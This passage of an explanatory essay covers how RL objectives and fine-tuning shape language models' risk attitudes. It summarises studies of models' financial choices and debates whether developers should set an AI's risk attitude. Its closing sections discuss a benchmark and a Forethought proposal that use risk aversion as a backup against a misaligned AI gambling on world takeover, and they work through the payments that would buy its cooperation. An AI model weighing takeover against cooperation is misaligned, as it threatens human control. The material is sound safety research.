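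The soft minimum also concentrates on criteria that a response fails while most others in its group pass, which are not necessarily the hardest criteria. If 15 of 16 responses pass a criterion, the one that fails gets a standardized score of about −3.9. If only one passes, each failure gets just −0.26, and if all fail, each gets 0. In noise-free runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the weakest criterion received 1.01 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 0.92 times under the hard minimum.

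When the researchers randomized that criterion's labels, its share rose to 1.19 under RVPO and 2.10 under the hard minimum, so both methods gave more weight to a useless signal. Performance is also sensitive to k. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

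Risk-seeking training makes sense when failures do little harm and a reliable checker can discard them. Suppose one policy's solutions have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another's have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The second policy is better for a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the best solution averages 2.51 from the first policy and 1.75 from the second.

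For pass-or-fail tasks, the corresponding measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses this measure as the reward and reports higher pass@k with no drop in pass@1.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, instead maximize the certainty equivalent (1/κ) log E_π[exp(κr)] with a positive κ. The average is over the policy being trained, whereas the formula for the maximum of J averages over the reference. The only change to the GRPO code is in the advantage, the number that determines how strongly to reinforce each response:

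A(y) = (1/κ) · (exp(κr(y)) / E_π[exp(κr)] − 1).

With 16 attempts and κ = 2, a lone success has an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 when training on the mean. A lone failure has an advantage of −0.43 instead of −0.94. The update reinforces rare successes more and penalizes rare failures less.

The next table shows what a one-point improvement in the success rate is worth, relative to an improvement from 50% to 51%.

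| Objective | Value of success rate p | From 1% to 2% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | p | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, κ = 2 | ½ log(1 + p(e² − 1)) | 3.9 | 0.58 |
| Pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 7.9 | 0.00003 |

Both alternatives are concave in p, so they are risk-seeking over the reward of one attempt but risk-averse over success rates across prompts. The table also supports Jiang and colleagues' argument for the exponential version, which still pushes the policy to improve on problems it nearly always solves.

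They argue that training on the mean gets stuck because a pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few familiar solutions. In a toy problem with 100 actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Policies trained with κ below 4 reached only 0.6, and those with κ of at least 4 found the best action. They also prove that a step of ordinary training can lower the best action's probability if another action is above average, whereas a step with a large enough κ always raises it.

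They then trained language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32.

| Model | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% and 37.5% | 21.3% and 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% and 45.3% | 28.6% and 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% and 48.1% | 30.3% and 53.1% |

For the 7B model, Pass@k Training scored 26.3% and 49.8% in the same comparison. These results are better evidence than safety-classifier scores, because each answer is either right or wrong. Reliability fell slightly. Of the problems in five of the benchmarks, 3% went from always solved under GRPO to solved only 60% to 100% of the time, and 1% went the other way. But 8% went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. For two of the five models in the pass@k comparison, the original model still did better than the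 risk-seeking one when given many attempts.

When a KL penalty is added to the exponential objective, setting the derivative to zero gives an optimal policy proportional to π0 · exp(w/(κβ)), where w = exp(κr)/E_π[exp(κr)]. For the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policies are as follows.

| What replaces the mean | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1, 5 | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
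| CVaR, α = 0.5 (risk-averse) | 0.000, 0.001, 0.998 | 4.99 | 2.29 |
| Nothing (ordinary objective) | 0.03, 0.07, 0.90 | 4.58 | 1.78 |
| Exponential, κ = 1 (risk-seeking) | 0.29, 0.24, 0.47 | 2.59 | 0.45 |

The risk-seeking policy gives the best response less often. Raising that response's share from 47% to 90% would add 0.64 to the certainty equivalent but 1.33 to the penalty. Once a good response is likely to appear within a few attempts, further reliability adds little to the objective, so the penalty keeps the policy near the reference and preserves variety.

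Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, combine the two terms in a method that trains a model on one unsolved problem. Only the best solution matters, so a policy with a very low average reward is acceptable if it sets a new record once. Their advantage is w − 1 minus a KL term. No single κ worked across tasks, so they set it separately for each starting solution. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), they choose κ so that the weights on a group of attempts have a KL divergence of log 2 nats from equal weights. This is the fixed-budget rule behind the entropic value at risk, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the weights. If one of 64 attempts beats the others, which are tied, it gets about 31% of the weight, however small its lead.

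Using the open model gpt-oss-120b and about $500 of computing per problem, the method improved the best known bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for Nvidia's H100 chip that runs in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human result. Because the method also restarts from promising earlier solutions, these results don't show how much the risk attitude contributed.

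Greater risk-seeking does not always increase exploration. Jiang and colleagues prove that beyond some point a larger κ slows progress toward the best action. *CURIO* (2026) warns that emphasizing high rewards strongly can neglect directions that score poorly now but would lead to higher rewards later. It adds a separate bonus for unusual tokens whose effect on the model's internal state is hard to predict.

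## The risk attitudes that trained language models show

A language model that gives financial advice shows an attitude to risk over money. This differs from the attitude to risk over reward in its training objective, and neither determines the other.

### Attitudes to reward and attitudes to money

Suppose a prompt offers a choice between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and the reference policy picks the toss 70% of the time. During training, the model writes an answer and a reward model scores the text. No coin is tossed, so the dollar amounts affect the reward only through what the graders thought of each answer.

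If the cautious answer, taking the $40, earns a reward of 1 and the other answer earns 0, the optimal policy takes the $40 54% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.2. Lowering β raises the risk coefficient over reward, which here makes the model more risk-averse over money. If the rewards are swapped, the policy takes the $40 only 14% of the time at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.2.

The two attitudes coincide if the reward is the money itself. KL-regularized training then teaches a trading agent to maximize average profit, while training it to imitate its most profitable runs makes it risk-seeking over money.

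One also can't infer the training objective from a model's choices. A model that takes the $40 may have learned caution from its pretraining text, from graders who preferred careful answers, or from a reward that rises less with each extra dollar.

### Caution after ethical fine-tuning

Training can change a model's attitude to risk even when the training data doesn't mention gambles. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five tasks from behavioral economics, repeating each task 100 times. The models stated their attitude to risk, rated their willingness to take risks, bet part of a sum of money, picked one of six gambles, and divided money between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds. Attitudes ranged from strongly risk-averse to risk-loving, even among models from the same family.

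The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 178 questions that pair a harmless, helpful or honest answer with a bad one. Mistral-7B, which started with the fewest ethical constraints, changed the most. Its accuracy on held-out ethical questions rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, and its willingness to take risks fell on every task.

| Task | Mistral-7B before | After fine-tuning on all 178 questions |
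|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet from $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Bet from $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 = safest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Allocation to the index fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The bet loses the stake with probability 67% and otherwise wins two and a half times the stake. It gains 15.5 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. A 10% increase in the ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% decrease in risk-taking, depending on the task, but this estimate is based on only five models.

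Prompts did little to reverse the change. When told to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, the original Mistral bet $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 out of $10, while the fully fine-tuned version bet nothing in each case. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias toward caution. But the fine-tuned model also put slightly more into the index fund when told to be risk-averse (3.61) than when told to be risk-neutral (3.43), which suggests that fine-tuning made it less responsive to instructions about risk as well as more cautious.

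The supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the good answers, without a reward or a KL penalty. The added caution must therefore come from the data or from side effects of the fine-tuning, not from the risk attitude of a KL-regularized objective.

The shift also affected business forecasts. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, used Mistral to read company earnings calls and score how much each firm would increase its investment. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for a version trained only on harmlessness and 0.001 for the fully fine-tuned version. Training on a single ethical quality lowered the scores but made them better predictors of what firms spent two quarters later. The fully fine-tuned model's scores had no statistically significant relationship with later spending. The paper warns that firms relying on such a model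 could invest far too little.

### Consistency across wordings and stakes

Measuring a model's risk attitude helps predict its behavior only if the attitude persists when the question changes. Ouyang and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same ranking from cautious to bold when the stakes rose. In the index-fund task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times.

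A stable ranking is compatible with many utility functions. The original Mistral bet 57% of its money when it had $10 and 59% when it had $100. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would bet the same number of dollars both times, provided it had enough. Mistral's behavior is closer to constant relative risk aversion, where bets grow in proportion to wealth.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured risk attitudes more precisely by having 12 models choose between portfolios with a single token. For open models they read the probabilities of the two answers directly. They assumed that a portfolio's value is

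V = μ − bR,

where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the average squared return, and b measures risk aversion. They then estimated b from the log-odds of each choice. All 12 models were risk-averse, with b between 0.003 and 0.011. To see what the difference means, compare a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The formula favors the second portfolio if b is below 0.0076, so Qwen3-8B (0.003) should choose it and Ministral-3-8B (0.011) should choose the first.

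The models always favored a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But most were sensitive to the order of the options. When offered two identical portfolios, several models almost always picked the one in the same position. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by asking each question in both orders, but someone who asks only once gets an uncorrected answer.

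Models that reason before answering are less sensitive to presentation than conversational models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people variations on three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff, and they barely depended on the order of the options or on whether the question described gains or losses. Leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to both. They also chose very differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities.

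In other work, the choices of small reasoning models look less orderly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a wide range of utility functions to models' choices between lotteries. The best fit predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a reasoning model of the same size, not far above guessing. A single risk coefficient would describe very little of such a model's behavior.

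Models can also give cautious answers for reasons other than a preference about risk. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models, whose median bid was $10 at the more random of two sampling settings. With the game limited to 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 bid its exact expected value, $21. The full game pays at least as much as the limited one for every sequence of tosses, so no utility function that increases with money can justify bidding less for it. The models probably repeat a familiar human answer to the full game and calculate the expected value when they can.

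*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked two OpenAI models to predict individual people's choices from demographic information. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the people made, and their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

### Training a chosen attitude

Developers can give a model a particular attitude to risk by choosing its training data. Wang and colleagues generated lottery choices from several utility functions and fine-tuned models on them with DPO, which is derived from the KL-regularized objective. On new lotteries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched a risk-averse target in 92% of cases and a strongly risk-seeking one in 98%, so the same type of objective produced opposite attitudes to financial risk. The effect was mostly limited to finance. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the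 fine-tuned models differed much less in their answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained attitude to risk extends to much larger stakes. Its benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, is motivated by the idea that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, so the risk aversion would have to carry over to enormous ones.

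The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The target was exponential utility with κ = −0.01 per dollar, under which the coin toss for $100 is worth $38. They then tested the model on gambles whose largest prizes were about 98 orders of magnitude greater than those in training. In each test question, a safe "Cooperate" option offered a higher chance of a smaller prize than the risky alternative.

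| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original Qwen3-8B | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in 300 of the questions two or three options are equally good | About 70% |
| DPO | Learns from 600 pairs that favor the risk-averse answer over the one with the highest expected value | 52% |
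| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal activations while it answers | 39% |

(These figures come from the July 2026 version. An earlier workshop abstract gave 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods and described the results of steering as mixed.)

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they conclude that the caution does not yet generalize consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best versions of Qwen3-8B took the risky option in nearly a third of cases. A reward model trained for the same purpose had an easier task, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons.

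The 2% baseline doesn't mean that the original model is risk-neutral. Qwen3-8B is mildly risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task. The benchmark's target is far more cautious, as a medium-stakes question shows. An agent with $70,000 in the bank chooses between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything;
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything.

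The average gains are $14,280 and $678,800. Even a risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth clearly prefers the second gamble, but the target agent chooses the first. At κ = −0.01, gains beyond about $1,000 add almost no utility, so only the probability of the loss matters. The agent would pay more than $69,000 to avoid either gamble. In questions like this, a model can find the target answer by picking the option with the smaller chance of loss, without weighing the amounts.

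In a follow-up study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the caution depends on the format of the questions. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four newer models to behave as if such a description were always in their prompt. They also trained each model with three of Zhang and colleagues' methods. On questions in new formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. On the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better.

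When the researchers let models choose how much to invest instead of giving them a list of options, those trained with the earlier methods often answered in the format of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble. The larger character-trained Gemma model, by contrast, was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a favorable bet. Character training also made all four models more inclined towards immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

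### An experiment to connect the two levels

The clearest way to connect the training objective to behavior would be to train copies of one model on the same data and reward but with different values of β, then measure how they choose between gambles. No published study appears to have done this.

The theory makes a definite prediction for the gambles used in training. In Buchanan and Foster's model, the log-odds of choosing option A over option B are k(Δμ − bΔR), where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B and k measures how sharply the model responds to differences in value. Suppose the reward for choosing a portfolio is μ − b*R, so that b* is the risk aversion built into the reward. Exponential tilting adds (Δμ − b*ΔR)/β to the log-odds. The optimal policy therefore has

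sharpness k + 1/β and risk aversion (kb + b*/β) / (k + 1/β).

The trained model's risk aversion is a weighted average of the reference model's and the reward's, and a smaller β gives more weight to the reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated k = 0.039 and b = 0.009. The table applies the formula to a nearly risk-neutral reward (b* = 0.0001) and a very cautious one (b* = 0.02).

| β | Sharpness | Risk aversion, nearly neutral reward | Risk aversion, cautious reward |
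|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.039 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.0072 | 0.0112 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.0026 | 0.0169 |
| 1 | 1.039 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |

Lowering β makes the model less risk-averse over money with one reward and more risk-averse with the other. Lowering β also makes choices sharper, so the experiment should measure sharpness and risk aversion separately. If a model picks a gamble 40% of the time and its sharpness increases fivefold, that share falls to 12% with no change in its risk aversion. Someone who looked only at how often the model gambled would wrongly conclude that it had become more cautious.

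A second set of runs could replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty or a cap on probability ratios, and compare models at equal KL divergence from the reference. A third could reward something unrelated to risk, such as correct mathematics. The objective has a separate optimum for each prompt, so it doesn't determine how the model responds to gambles that never appear in training. If risk attitudes still changed with β, the cause would be how the network generalizes.

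Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied the KL coefficient, β, but measured performance on general benchmarks. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but training was more robust with a 70-billion-parameter one. Ge and colleagues measured how open models chose between gambles at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect of either DPO or reinforcement learning. They suspect that the earlier supervised stage creates most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. But each stage changes the data as well as the objective, so comparing stages can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

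*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and generally uses balanced data before the final stage so that models enter it with no strong preference. An experiment on risk could also start from a model with no strong risk preference, then train it at several values of β, using a fixed reward model like Zhang and colleagues'.

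## Whether developers should choose an AI system's risk attitude

Even if developers could predict how training changes a model's attitude to risk, they would still have to decide whether to set that attitude deliberately or accept whatever results. This decision applies both to the attitude to risk in reward that is part of the training objective and to the attitude to risks involving money, time or safety that appears in the system's behavior.

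The argument from utility theory and the case for keeping the present default are about the training objective, while the proposals to match the user's attitude, to be cautious on behalf of others, or to make AI systems reluctant to gamble for resources are about behavior. Changing β would not implement any of these proposals, because a lower β only makes the model follow more closely whichever attitude the reward favors.

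### If reward measured utility

On one view, developers don't need to choose a risk attitude separately from the reward. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function for which ranking the gambles by average utility reproduces that person's ranking. The axioms require the person to be able to compare any two gambles, to have no circular preferences, to treat no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and to keep two gambles in the same order after each is mixed with the same third gamble. If reward were this utility, the policy with the highest average reward would already take the right risks.

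If the reward already reflects a person's caution about risk, any further adjustment would count that caution twice. Suppose a user has square-root utility for money and the reward equals that utility. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has a mean reward of 5, the same as a sure $25, and the user values the two equally. If developers then replace the mean with the entropic certainty equivalent at κ = −0.2, the toss is worth 2.83, the same as a sure $8, so the agent would sell it for about a third of what it is worth to the user.

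Taken literally, the argument also gives no reason to include the KL penalty. If the reward captures everything the user cares about, distance from a reference model does not in itself make the user worse off. Developers would need the penalty only because training is imperfect or the reward contains errors.

The argument fails for most current systems because their rewards are not utilities. A reward model fitted to comparisons estimates log-odds of preference, which don't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose 90% of people prefer a clear answer with the right drug dose to a rambling answer with the right dose, and 90% prefer the rambling answer to a clear one with a dangerous dose. If the dangerous answer's reward is set to 0, the rambling answer's is 2.20 and the clear, correct answer's is 4.39. An agent that maximizes mean reward would be indifferent between writing the rambling answer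 and calling an unreliable tool that returns the clear, correct answer half the time and the dangerous one otherwise.

A patient might accept the tool only if it is right at least 99% of the time. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, that threshold defines the utility of the rambling response as 0.99, on a scale where the dangerous answer is 0 and the clear, correct one is 1. Developers could therefore try to learn utilities by asking people to compare gambles instead of sure outcomes.

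The difficulty is that people's choices between gambles are inconsistent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews experiments in which different measures of risk aversion ranked the same people in different orders. It also describes a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

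No utility function can produce both choices. With u(0) = 0, the first requires 0.11 · u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Someone who trusts the axioms can call this a mistake, but the axioms don't determine which choice to correct. A developer who wants the reward to measure such a person's utility has to decide that, and so still has to choose a risk attitude.

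### Matching the user

A natural proposal is that an AI system acting for someone should have that person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each has a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds would make the same plan for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

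An assistant that is risk-neutral about money would misrepresent most people's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by the economists Holt and Laury in which, depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral.

How much this matters depends on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and it pays off. If caution is only a means of ending up with money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has wronged the client despite making them richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues connect the first view with *off-the-shelf tools*, for which developers set the risk attitude and users choose among products, and the second with *proxy agents*, which represent a user and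 should copy that user's attitude.

Copying a user's attitude to risk requires knowing which of the user's attitudes to copy. In a table of hypothetical portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to $389,519 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one. An investor who hates losing money in any single year will choose the conservative portfolio, but the same investor may also worry about having too little at retirement. An assistant that learns from the investor's reaction to each year's result would serve the first concern and neglect the second.

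Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favor coarse matching. They would ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sort them into five classes. Before an international flight, an agent would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours early and the boldest users one hour early. The agent could then adjust within a single domain, such as travel, without assuming that the user feels the same way about investments. In one study they cite, people's self-rated willingness to take risks in different areas of life correlated at about 0.5, so a general rating is informative but leaves much unexplained.

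Matching a user's risk attitude also needs limits, since some attitudes endanger other people. A self-driving car that copied a user's extreme aversion to being late might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of controls. The system could defer fully to the user, defer but rule out unreasonable settings, or use a single attitude fixed by the developer. They also want developers to publish their systems' track records. An AI travel agent's record, for example, would include the share of flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports.

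Letting users choose a setting doesn't transfer all the responsibility to them. Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems create "responsibility gaps", where neither the developer nor the user had enough control to be blamed for a harm and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed. Clatterbuck and colleagues answer that such harms usually result from people and machines acting together, so the people who design or supervise the system can still be responsible. They compare these people to an adult who directs a child to rob a bank.

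Their main example of how developers can get this wrong is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators said the probable cause was that the test driver was distracted by a phone, and prosecutors charged only the driver. But Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. A user who approves an agent's risky plan at the last moment, without knowing the odds, is in a similar position.

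A single KL coefficient can't match the different risk attitudes of different users. Those attitudes have to enter through the reward, instructions, or an extra input to the model, like the risk level in Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned fine-tuning.

### One gamble or thousands

A user and a developer with the same tastes can still disagree about a gamble, because the user faces it once and the developer's system faces it thousands of times. The moral proxy problem, as Thoma (2022) calls it in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, is the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. If it acts for an individual user, developers should consider each decision separately, as a person in that situation would. If it acts for the company or for society, they should consider the combined effect of all the decisions such agents make.

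Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. The mean gain is $125, but many people would refuse the bet. They would be more willing to accept 100 such bets, because the total is then likely to be positive. The table shows what happens if an AI system accepts one bet for each of its users. (The middle row assumes that the average payoff is roughly normally distributed.)

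| Relationship between the bets | Standard deviation of the average payoff, 100 users | 10,000 users | Chance of an overall loss, 100 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $87.50 | $8.75 | 6.7% | Practically zero |
| Correlation of 0.1 between any two | $289 | $277 | 33% | 33% |
| All depend on the same coin | $875 | $875 | 50% | 50% |

With independent bets, the developer can be almost certain of a total gain, and refusing the bets for 10,000 users would forgo an average of $1.25 million. Even a small correlation changes this. With n users and a correlation of ρ between any two bets, the variance of the average payoff is

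σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of one bet, here $875. Adding users shrinks the second term but not the first.

Copies of the same model are likely to have correlated results because they share the same weights and therefore the same mistakes. If thousands of trading agents misread the same news in the same way, the developer's situation is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Averaging over many users then gives no protection, so the developer has as much reason for caution as a single user.

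*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, an earlier talk from the Global Priorities Institute (2020), describes the dilemma in its abstract. People tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory implies this is irrational but does not identify which attitude should change. How risk-averse an artificial agent should be then depends on whose proxy it is, and the abstract calls both options undesirable. In its example, an agent that refuses every bet leaves the users worse off as a group, almost certainly if the bets are independent. An agent that accepts every bet exposes each user to a 50% chance of losing $750, a risk the user would have refused.

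Which perspective is appropriate depends partly on whether users can share the proceeds. Suppose each user has exponential utility with κ = −0.001 per dollar. A single bet then has a certainty equivalent of −$217. If 100 users agree to split the total of 100 independent bets equally, each share is worth $121 to its owner. If they can't share, each still faces a bet worth −$217, however good the total looks to the developer. Users can share financial losses this way through an insurer, but they can't share injuries from self-driving cars.

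Self-driving cars also interact, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short version of Thoma's argument, notes that someone designing all the cars can ask which driving styles are safest together, while someone deciding for one car must take the others' behavior as given. It adds that the choice between these perspectives can matter even without such interactions, whenever there is risk.

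KL-regularized training reflects the aggregate perspective by default. It averages over prompts and over chance events in the environment, so it gives no extra weight to users who lose. This is defensible when the gambles are independent and the losses are small or easy to share, but harder to defend when one shared error could harm many users at once.

### Caution on behalf of others

Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's Risk Principle, as Clatterbuck and colleagues report it, someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken, the driver needs everyone's permission to set out without repairing them, but does not need permission to repair them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

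Buchak's own theory of risk, risk-weighted expected utility, doesn't build caution into the utility function. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), with the sum starting at i = 2.

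If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, because p² is smaller than p for any uncertain improvement. For example, if utility equals the amount won or lost, a coin toss between winning 200 and losing 100 has a value of −100 + 0.25 · 300 = −25, although its mean is 50.

This is a cautious counterpart of best-of-n sampling. Squaring the probabilities gives the expected value of the *worse* of two independent tosses, and the worse toss is −100 three times out of four. The theory also fits Allais's example. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the certain million is worth 1 and the first gamble is worth 0.990. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012.

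An agent of this kind can refuse a single gamble but accept many repetitions of it. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the bet that wins $1,000 or loses $750 is worth −$312.50, so the agent refuses it. But 100 independent bets together are worth about $7,560, so the agent would accept the whole set. An exponential agent never reverses in this way, because the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. At κ = −0.001, one bet is worth about −$217 and 100 bets are worth about −$21,700, even though the chance of an overall loss on the 100 bets is only 6.7%.

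Clatterbuck and colleagues object to the Risk Principle because, under it, exposure to losses counts as a harm but missing out on gains does not. A client whose adviser invests too cautiously is less likely to lose money but also less likely to become rich, and so has reason to complain. Treating losses as more important than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the principle can't serve as a neutral reason for risk aversion.

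The objection is weaker for severe, irreversible harms. The carpool example is persuasive because the passengers would lose a few minutes in one case and might lose their lives in the other. A developer could follow the principle for harms like these without applying it to restaurant bookings or small purchases. They would normally do this by giving severe harms much lower rewards, or by training on the worst outcomes as risk-averse fine-tuning does, since the KL penalty does not depend on who bears a loss.

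### Aversion to gambling for resources

The most ambitious proposal would use risk aversion to make a misaligned AI system less dangerous. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organization, argues that companies should train AI systems to treat resources such as money and computing power as having diminishing marginal utility. The main aim would still be to give the systems good goals, with risk aversion as a backup in case that failed. The recommended utility function is

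u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This belongs to the same exponential family as the certainty equivalent behind the KL penalty, but with κ = −α, so the sign is reversed, and it applies to wealth instead of reward.

Forethought considers an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If the system is risk-neutral in resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. If it also put the chance of their keeping the promise at only 51%, they would have to offer more than 98%.

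Now suppose the system has the exponential utility function with α = 0.01. A successful takeover brings so much wealth that its utility is practically 1, and a failed one leaves it with nothing and a utility of 0, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is better if

0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires exp(−0.01x) < 1/51, or x > 100 ln 51. This is $393.18. Forethought gives the answer as about $394 and converts it into a wage of about 10 cents a day.

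More generally, if p is the chance of receiving the payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the payment has to exceed (1/α) · ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Payment required at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 |
| 50% | 50% or more | No amount is enough |

The offer's credibility matters far more than its size, so the proposal stops working when the system is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes that, by then, earlier and weaker systems will have helped researchers align the stronger ones.

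### Why exponential, and how averse

Forethought prefers exponential utility partly because it has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh every risk. Exponential utility also has constant absolute risk aversion, so a system would not become bolder as it grew richer, and trainers could judge whether a choice was correct without knowing how much wealth the system thought it had. Forethought expects that a reflective system would have little reason to abandon this attitude, because exponential agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and don't reverse their choices when independent gambles are repeated.

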